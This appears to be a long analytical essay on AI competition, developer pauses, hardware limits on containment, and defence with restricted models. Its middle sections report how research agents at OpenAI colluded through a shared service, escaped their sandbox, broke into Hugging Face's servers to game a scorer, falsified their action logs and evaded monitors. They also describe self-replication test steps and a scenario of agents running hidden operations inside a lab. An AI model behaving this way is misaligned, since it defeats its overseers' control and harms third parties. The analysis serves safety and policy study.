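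Anthropic relaxed some restrictions because of customer demand, although the company may also have thought them unnecessary. It refused to relax the remaining two for the department, one of the most powerful buyers in the world. This contradicts a strong version of the objection, in which no developer is able to refuse. It doesn't contradict a weaker version, because the department can still buy from a developer that accepts its terms.

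The ruling also lets the government punish a company directly for keeping restrictions, even if no competitor outsells it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that agencies could use the same law against other American suppliers whose limits conflict with the government's plans. This may change, because Anthropic asked in October for a new hearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably take the case.

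### Pauses by single companies

Since the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped training while their rivals carried on, or announced that they would. Developers would not do this if competition left them no choice.

| Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its most advanced models | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment | Training had resumed by September |
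| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | To strengthen safeguards and alignment | Planned to start in January 2027 |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work during the August pause, after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

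OpenAI spent those days having teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it restarted training. A leading developer therefore added a restriction during a race. The fixes may be incomplete. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

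OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might hold it responsible. These pauses therefore fit models of a shared disaster less well than the model in *To regulate or not*, where the careless team bears the risk. That model gives less reason to expect a developer to pause when the danger would fall mainly on other people.

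Anthropic's delay is harder for the critics to explain. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and denied that any safety incident had caused it. Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of safety before it trained the next generation of models. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Nobody had agreed to wait with Anthropic, and in February it had declined to promise such a delay.

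The delay is also limited, because smaller research projects continue and, as Amodei acknowledged, will make up some of the lost time. A company can also have a financial reason to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if laboratories stop spending billions on an endless race. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article, reports this argument.

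### Calls for a common slowdown

Developers' staff and leaders have also asked for rules that would slow everyone at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for an immediate pause.

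On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. President Trump resisted the idea, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list his opposition among the obstacles, along with the profit motive and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models, also disagreed.

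These statements fit the competition explanation, since people who thought the restraints unnecessary would not ask the government to impose them. But David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suspected a selfish motive. After Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Sacks called its proposals "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports his comments.

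His criticism is stronger for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. A compulsory \$10 million audit, for example, would cost Anthropic about 0.06 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026, but it would cost a start-up with \$20 million in yearly revenue half of that revenue. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but he has not said where the threshold should be.

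He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. This would most hurt companies whose models already do much of their research, including Anthropic. The proposed wait is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the audits are.

UA.News reports that authorities could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. By early December the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there was no new law. Each pause so far has therefore been one company's own decision.

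### Whether rivals gained from the pauses

In Kokotajlo's example of an extremely fast race, a project loses everything because it finishes 100 days late. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is planned to last at least 42 days. Neither is long enough to test whether a company can delay for 100 days without losing the race.

The financial evidence is mixed. OpenAI said in September that it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November and raised \$81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history. If OpenAI waited because of safety, it may have let Anthropic raise a great deal of money first. But OpenAI was also missing its internal revenue targets, which would give any company a reason to wait.

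Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, but a pause in training would affect sales only months later, when the model would otherwise have gone on sale.

Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced its delay, to \$106.45, well above the \$83 at which it had first sold them. But a broker recommended the shares that day and a major stock index added them, so the rise is only weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

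Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. According to UA.News, Yahoo Finance expects a longer pause to affect the company's business in the second half of 2027. An extension would be a harder test than anything in 2026, because Anthropic, now with public shareholders, would have to keep waiting while its competitors trained their next models.

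## Who has the hardware, and whether it keeps a system contained

A developer that waits cannot stop a less careful rival from building an unrestricted system. Monroe answered that the few such systems could not leave the lab, because each needs thousands of accelerators. But the hardware needed depends on whether someone is training a leading model, running one copy of it, altering a model they already hold, or running many copies at once. Training takes about ten thousand times as many accelerators as running one copy, so thousands of companies may be able to run a system that only a few can build.

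### Monroe's estimates and the replies

Monroe estimated hardware needs in H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that most developers used in 2023. He thought the AI of the time, which he considered subhuman, needed about 128 to run, and that a human-level system might need around 1,000. For a superhuman system he suggested anything from 2,000 to 100,000, because he believed each further gain in ability takes several times more computing than the last. In his exchange with Manheim he settled on 10,000. Authorities could record where every group of that size is, or find it by its heat and electricity use, and those would be the only places to look for an escaped system.

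He also argued that an escaped system could not spread itself across many small computers, because the parts of a model must exchange large amounts of data as they work.

A commenter who had led an engineering team at Google was less confident. He could already run a model close to the free ChatGPT of the time on an expensive home computer, and he estimated that the best GPT-4 model needed roughly ten times as much hardware. He thought a dangerous AGI might need 10 to 10,000 times more than that, or 100 to 100,000 accelerators. Authorities could probably keep track of every site with 1,000 or more, he thought, but sites with 100 would be harder to track, and a machine with 10 could be hidden in "almost any room in any building". He also pointed out that the human brain weighs about a kilogram and uses 20 watts, so physics does not require an AGI to occupy a large building.

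Another commenter objected that later AGIs would need less hardware than the first, since early AGIs might design far more efficient successors. Monroe replied that if a system as complex as the brain needs the memory of 800 H100s, or 64,000 gigabytes, fitting it on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes would take an 8,000-fold reduction. By comparison, he noted, steam engines started at about 0.5 percent efficiency and can never exceed 100 percent, so they could improve at most 200-fold. The commenter answered that physics sets that limit for engines, and nobody has a comparable theory for intelligence.

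Nobody can settle that argument yet, but the containment claim doesn't depend on it. A hundredfold reduction, from 1,000 accelerators to 10, is within the range Monroe accepted for steam engines, and it would be enough to let the system run in almost any room.

### Training a leading model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second is a reasonable average. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of H100s needed to finish in that time is

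$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 160{,}000.$$

At 700 watts each, these chips alone draw 112 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 American homes. Monroe is right that nobody can hide such a site easily. Chips newer than the H100 are faster, so the same run would now need fewer of them.

A patient developer can use fewer chips for longer. With 16,000 H100s, the run would take about two and a half years, and with 1,000 it would take 40 years. The commenters disagreed about cost because they assumed different numbers of chips and run lengths. Monroe priced a run one fifth as large at \$4.1 billion, assuming that the developer would buy 166,000 H100s and finish in a month. Another commenter suggested 15,000 chips for about 150 days, which would cost \$110 million to \$270 million at his rental prices of \$2 to \$5 an hour. At the same prices, Grok 4's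 350 million chip-hours would cost \$0.7 billion to \$1.7 billion.

However a developer pays, only large companies and governments can train at this scale. But these are the developers under competitive pressure, and needing hardware gives them no reason to choose a restricted design.

### Running one copy

To run a model, an operator mainly needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them could barely hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and two standard servers with eight H100s each have enough for both, at 1,280 gigabytes in total.

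Real models fit this estimate. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025, has a trillion weights. Moonshot listed 16 accelerators, each with more memory than an H100, as the smallest installation for long texts. GLM-5, released in early 2026 by another Chinese company, Z.ai, has about 744 billion weights, which would fit on ten H100s if each weight took one byte. Operators can also store weights less precisely, at half a byte each, so that a trillion fit on a single eight-chip server, usually with some loss of quality.

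In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, investigated an attack on its systems. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. The software developer Simon Willison describes how the company then switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, a later model in this series whose licence lets anyone use it. The model helped Hugging Face work out what had happened. Running their own copy would also let attackers avoid the commercial models' refusals.

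At \$2 an hour each, 16 H100s cost about \$23,000 a month. The software-maintenance company from the earlier sections has a budget of \$30,000 a month, so it could run a trillion-parameter model without any developer's permission. Monroe's figure of 128 is eight times what the company would need for this, though it may be a fair estimate of what a company needs to serve many customers at once.

Monroe was also too confident that scattered computers cannot share the work. In 2022 a research project called Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, across ordinary graphics cards connected over the internet. It produced about one token (a word or part of a word) per second. At that speed, an agent would need about 28 hours for a job that involves writing 100,000 tokens. Monroe's point therefore holds only for fast agents.

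### Altering a model and running many copies

Anyone who has a model's weights can change its behaviour with further training, which takes far less computing than creating the model. Huang and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful questions with only 1,000 examples, and further training can also weaken such refusals.

Many restrictions on AI systems, such as memory limits, output checks and approval steps, exist only in the software around the model. Someone who copies the weights gets none of that software and can use the weights to build an agent instead. A developer that publishes a restricted system's weights has therefore supplied most of what others need to build an unrestricted one.

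Hardware limits an unrestricted system most in how many copies of it can run. One installation can serve many agents at once because it can process several texts together. If a two-server installation can serve 50 agents, then 1,200 agents need 24 installations, or 384 accelerators, which rent for about \$560,000 a month. At that rate, the cluster that trained Grok 4 could serve half a million agents.

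| Purpose | Hardware, in H100s | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | About 160,000 for 90 days | Large companies and governments |
| Alter a model | Far less than for training | Many organisations that hold the weights |
| Run one copy | About 16 | A business with \$23,000 a month |
| Run 1,200 agents | About 400 | A business with \$560,000 a month |

An unrestricted system in private hands will therefore probably run at a smaller scale than it would at its developer. Whether it is harmless at that scale depends on what a few dozen agents can do.

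### How fast the barrier falls

All these figures describe one moment, and the hardware needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. This is true even though training the world's best model has taken more and more hardware for years. The containment claim is about a fixed level, the one at which a system becomes dangerous.

Better methods account for much of this. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Monroe accepted that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. The table applies both rates to a model as good as Grok 4. It assumes that rent starts at \$2 an hour and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years.

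| Years later | H100s for 90 days, with better methods | Rental cost, with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | \$690 million |
| 2 | 20,000 | \$50 million |
| 4 | 2,500 | \$3.6 million |
| 6 | 310 | \$260,000 |

The later rows are rough extrapolations. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023, and their estimate has a wide margin of error, about 5 to 14 months. Progress could also slow, and leading laboratories now keep many of their methods secret. But even if methods improved only half as fast, the cost would fall about 24-fold in four years.

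Running a model gets cheaper too. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of matching a given test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Prices also reflect competition between sellers, so hardware needs probably fell more slowly. In a more direct comparison that year, Epoch found that the best models small enough to run on one top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on several tests. If that pattern held for dangerous abilities, then within about a year one gaming card could run a model as capable as a system that needs 16 accelerators today.

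Most outsiders don't need to train a model, because they can download an open-weight one. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The true lag may be longer if, as Bengio suspected, developers have fitted open-weight models too closely to benchmarks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* predicted that many outside models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI sells closed models and may gain from worry about open ones, but its prediction is consistent with Epoch's earlier estimate.

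Monroe raised the possibility that hardware could instead help contain a system, because future models might run well only on new, specialised chips, which their makers could keep in a few known places. The newest chips run the newest models much faster, and a model designed around them could be nearly useless on older hardware. But even if a closed developer designs for specialised chips, others can still design for ordinary ones, and developers who publish their weights usually want many people to be able to run them.

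### Scattered training sites and smuggled chips

Counting large buildings is also less useful when developers split a training run among several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres. If a developer spread 160,000 H100s over 40 sites, each would hold 4,000 chips drawing 2.8 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. The developer would still need fast connections between the sites and a very large order of chips, so an inspector with the sales records could find the sites.

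Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation of leading runs, though they were growing faster. For now, distributing training helps a company that already owns the hardware but does little for a small group that wants to train a leading model in secret.

The United States has tried since October 2022 to control who gets the hardware by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The former Google engineer thought these controls had mostly failed, because Nvidia designed new chips to fit just inside the rules and smugglers brought in restricted ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

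That is slightly fewer than the 160,000 H100s in the training calculation, so one buyer would have needed nearly all of them to match Grok 4 in 90 days. The same chips could run about 8,750 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Leaky controls can therefore still slow the training of leading models while doing almost nothing to stop people from running existing ones. The American government also loosened the rules in January 2026, when it began to consider, case by case, exports to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100.

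Monroe wanted to go further and sell the public only accelerators that lack the parts for connecting them into clusters. This would help against models that need 16 chips, but not against those that fit on one. Others have proposed licensing or capping large amounts of computing, which raises separate questions about enforcement.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The argument so far has been about whether someone outside the lab could run a dangerous system. Monroe also claimed that a system tied to a large cluster could not get out. OpenAI accidentally tested this claim in July 2026, which led to the first of the pauses described in the previous section.

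OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in commercial products to see the models' full ability. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be especially persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

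The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found that they could leave messages for each other through a shared service for installing software, and then found that they could use it to access the internet.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records on OpenAI's premises for the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They could already calculate the hidden text for any task, but wrongly expected the scorer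 to check how they had got it. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The break-in was still serious. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control in several places and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) adds that they used four accounts on four other services after finding the login details exposed online. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no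 malicious intent. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

### Whether the weights left OpenAI

OpenAI does not report that any model's weights left its machines. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's accelerators throughout, and their commands passed through the sandbox and the internet to other companies' computers. On the public evidence, Monroe was right that the systems stayed where the hardware was, but they did not have to leave it to attack another company.

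OpenAI does not appear to have stated outright that no weights were copied, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how far the security breach went. On 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached stored passwords and keys. OpenAI has not said whether this would have let them copy any weights. It later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and removed the other copies.

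Even if none of the weights were copied to outside computers, that is weak evidence that they could not have been. The agents were trying to pass a test, and copying themselves elsewhere would not have helped, so they had little reason to try.

### What a known location was worth

Monroe also argued that large clusters make misbehaviour riskier for the system, because if people can trace an attack to the machines running the model, they can shut it down there. In this case OpenAI did shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing, though the dates show that this took time.

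| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the messages, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
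| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and blocks the test from running at all |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use and training of the research model |

The attack happened at least a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI found the link only after a separate alert about its own systems, when staff discovered stolen login details matching those Hugging Face had already replaced.

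Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the earlier warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to a faster response. It says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would probably have been enough to stop the attack if someone had acted on the alert, but staff did not act on an alert in June.

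A known cluster with an off switch is still much better than an unknown one. When many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those that coordinated the attack, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. If the same agents had been running on rented machines under a false name, neither company could have stopped them so completely. But a switch helps only when the people who control it know they should use it, and agents this fast can do a great deal of harm before then.

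The developer also controls the off switch. In Monroe's account, the danger comes from a system that escapes an owner who wants it back. But a developer that runs an unrestricted system on purpose, because it earns more, does not want to turn it off.

### An unauthorised system inside the lab

Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks agents may not need to leave the AI company's computers, because they could set up a hidden operation there. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she warns that they could then weaken the monitoring that might expose them and bring newer, more capable models into the group, while the company went on supplying electricity and chips. She wrote in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to establish such an operation within six months.

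If she is right, the lab is the best place for an unsafe system that needs a lot of hardware, because the hardware is there. Containment would then depend on whether the lab's staff can see what their machines are doing.

Some of what happened supports her. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents whose records they studied had falsified part of those records by appearing to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people read the same records. On 19 July, agents from a different research model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access, even though they had no memory of the earlier agents' work.

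This is also a problem for Monroe's stateless pipeline, which relies on every job starting fresh. If any shared service lets one job leave a note for another, the system as a whole has a memory. OpenAI reports that its agents often started doing this during training, when one agent saved notes for itself and others found them.

But the falsified records the investigators noticed were small and fairly obvious tests, and no agent in the records they studied succeeded in rewriting the history of its own actions. A hidden operation would have to survive rebuilt servers, changed passwords and searches by people who now expect it. Cotra presents the six months as her own view. A reader asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines connected to nothing else. OpenAI had left the agents a way to install software because some tasks needed it, and the agents used it to get out.

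The incident is also weaker evidence about commercial agents than about research ones. OpenAI had asked these models to attack software, removed their safeguards and let some of them work for far longer than customers can. In preliminary tests that OpenAI ran after the incident, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products made the models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that restrictions that are fairly easy to add would have prevented much of the harm.

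### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied more directly whether a model could copy itself elsewhere. Its 2025 test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 groups and divides the job into four parts: get money and computing power, take the weights from the developer, install a copy on new machines, and keep it running.

The best of the five models AISI tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of the groups, and in 9 on the hardest version of each task. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and take weights from poorly protected servers. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that none was yet a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported that success on its self-replication tests had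 risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work.

In the RepliBench figures, a model passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of passing. In a real escape, the failed attempts might well alert someone. AISI also tested most of the steps separately. If a model has a 60 percent chance at each of the four parts, and the parts are independent, it completes the whole job only 13 percent of the time.

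However, a group of agents gets many tries. If 20 agents each had an independent 13 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 94 percent of the time. Their chances would not be independent, since a strong defence would stop all of them. But the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can also tell each other which defences are weak. The models AISI tested in 2025 were considerably less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so their scores are better evidence of the trend than of what agents can do now.

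None of these tests required a model to move a trillion weights out of a well-guarded laboratory, where size is a real obstacle. Sending 1,000 gigabytes takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. It takes 93 days if the developer limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, which gives the developer that long to notice. OpenAI's new defences include alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data. Limiting outgoing data may contain a system more reliably than its hardware requirements do, because a copy needs only 16 accelerators once it arrives. But the limit protects only weights that a developer has kept private, and anyone can already download GLM-5.2.

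## Using restricted systems and rules against the unrestricted ones

Restricted designs could make the world safer even when capable open models are available, if their owners can use them to protect other people or if governments can stop developers from building the most dangerous unrestricted systems.

### Fighting dangerous models with reliable ones

In his 2023 exchange with Manheim, Monroe proposed using restricted models to make weapons against dangerous ones and to plan how to fight them. He also wanted people to disconnect important machines from the internet, run software that engineers have mathematically proved correct, and keep some human supervision over robots on large jobs. He thought this plan was realistic, unlike a pause.

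He also suggested a voluntary measure, modelled on the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear warheads. He said the United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union, and AI laboratories could likewise give away software that makes models less likely to escape or misbehave. This would narrow the performance gap, because a builder who gets a restriction for free gains less by leaving it out. It would not help with a builder who wants the system to do what the software prevents.

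Whether defence works depends partly on how much each side can deploy. Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea. Its arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. He expects humanity to survive a hostile superintelligence as long as defenders have much more computing power than attackers.

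Let $C_D$ and $C_A$ be the computing that defenders and attackers use. Let $r$ be the work a restricted system does per unit of computing, compared with an unrestricted one, and $k$ the work it takes to stop an attack for each unit spent on mounting it. Defence then succeeds, very roughly, if

$$r\,C_D > k\,C_A.$$

If defenders have 50 times the attackers' computing power and their restricted models do 60 percent as much work per unit of it, they can do 30 times as much work as the attackers. That is enough if $k$ is 20 but not if it is 40. Defenders can therefore make up for a moderate performance gap by using more computing power, which a company competing at equal cost cannot do.

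Nobody has measured $k$, and it surely differs between kinds of attack. Barak expects the largest attacks to become disproportionately difficult. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think it very likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that attackers may have better tools for a while, even where defenders eventually win. A favourable average is not enough if one successful attack could be catastrophic.

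Restrictions can also hinder defenders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked so quickly that a defender that needed human approval for every response might have acted too late. People can approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting a server. Refusals can also be a problem, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack.

### What early access has achieved

Defenders also need time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, before the public can use it. Anthropic committed \$100 million in usage credits. The programme limits who can use the model rather than its design, and Mythos Preview can run a group of agents that search code together.

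Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers results up to 22 May, reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers for repairs.

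| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as this serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(Some of the 530 reports rely only on Claude's assessment of how serious the flaw is.)

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic notes that much of the usual 90-day period for fixing them remained, and that it had probably missed some patches. But it reports that maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It expects nearly 3,900 of the flaws it has found to prove real and serious. If attackers get a comparable open model three months later, the average lag in Epoch's estimate, maintainers would have to patch about 300 flaws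 a week to finish by then.

This is the same problem as the engineer's 12 minutes in the software-maintenance service. Searching for flaws has become much faster, but people still check them and install the repairs. Companies that repair their own code do better. For example, customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

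In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches, and he criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already have equally good tools, and the programme gives defenders little or no lead. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders can't check its totals. As outside evidence that the model is unusually good at attacking, Anthropic cites the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

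Early access has clearly helped large organisations find flaws, but as of May it was still unclear whether the owners of widely used software could repair them before attackers caught up.

To speed up defenders' work, Anthropic has also begun letting approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. This would address the kind of refusal Hugging Face encountered, but it depends on Anthropic correctly judging who is asking.

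### Asking an oracle to design its successors

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019), suggests a way for a restricted system to keep up with unrestricted ones. If an oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent.

Byrnes offered the post with low confidence, and in 2022 he added a warning that it contains errors and "is certainly not reflective of my current thinking". His authorship is therefore no reason to accept its arguments, but they are still among the clearest replies to the objection.

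A commenter replied that an oracle able to answer questions about technology nobody has invented would already be very advanced, so the hard part would be over. Barak's doubt about timing is more damaging. He expects no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents, so people will not have time to get the safe design before they need it. He would instead devote a large, fixed share of computing to safety throughout. Events since then support his view, because developers already use agents for much of their own research while agents are sold to the public.

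### Why Byrnes thought oracles make agreement easier

Byrnes also argued that the objection applies to every safe design. An agent that avoids large effects on the world will achieve less than one that doesn't, and someone will always be tempted to try the more powerful version. At some point, technical solutions won't be enough, and people will have to agree not to build certain systems. He proposed stopping at oracles, which could provide most of the benefits by helping people invent things and think clearly. If he is right, the objection is no reason to prefer a safe agent to an oracle, because the agent would also have to compete with unsafe systems.

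Byrnes gave two reasons why an agreement that stopped at oracles would be easier to keep. One is a technical barrier. A rogue employee could take a safe agent and delete the code that makes it ask permission, whereas turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. He admitted that this barrier was probably not very high and might not exist. With language models the barrier is low, since a short program can execute whatever the model recommends.

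Byrnes's other reason is that inspectors could check compliance with a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." A rule allowing agents with sufficiently low impact would lead to endless arguments about what counts as sufficient. He assumed that someone had already built oracles that answer honestly and don't manipulate people, and he claimed only that his rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives.

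Following Byrnes's rule would mean giving up far more now than when he proposed it. A reader asked whether a version of Siri that could call an ambulance would count as an agent, and Byrnes said it would. By that standard, a ban would cover the coding agents that companies now sell. Byrnes meant to exempt narrow systems, though he wasn't sure how to define them.

His commenters found two further weaknesses. First, a person who technically remains in control may make little difference in practice. Claude Code users approved nearly all of its permission requests, which supports this point. Second, an inspector could confirm that a system's only output is a screen without learning that the person reading it always does what the system recommends.

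The same commenter argued that the boundary with narrow AI would blur. A company or government that has profited from every previous upgrade will insist the next one is still narrow, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Governments are unlikely to ban narrow AI, so they may never have a clear point to intervene. Byrnes accepted that if no agreement of this kind can work, it doesn't matter which one would be easier.

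### Aguirre's proposal to bar the combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would restrict systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack one of these. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and an oracle can be general and intelligent but passive.

He would begin with liability, because governments can change it faster than they can set up a regulator. Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies involved. Executives could be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law, and judges could order dangerous work to stop. A developer that showed its system to be weak,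 narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only ordinary liability for fault.

This would raise the developer's own loss, which the inequality compares with the extra profit. In the earlier example, the maintenance company's agent had a 2 percent chance of causing a \$10 billion loss, of which the company could pay only \$1 billion. If victims could recover the other \$9 billion from the laboratory that supplied the model, the laboratory's expected loss would be \$180 million, which would give it a strong reason to refuse the sale or insist on restrictions.

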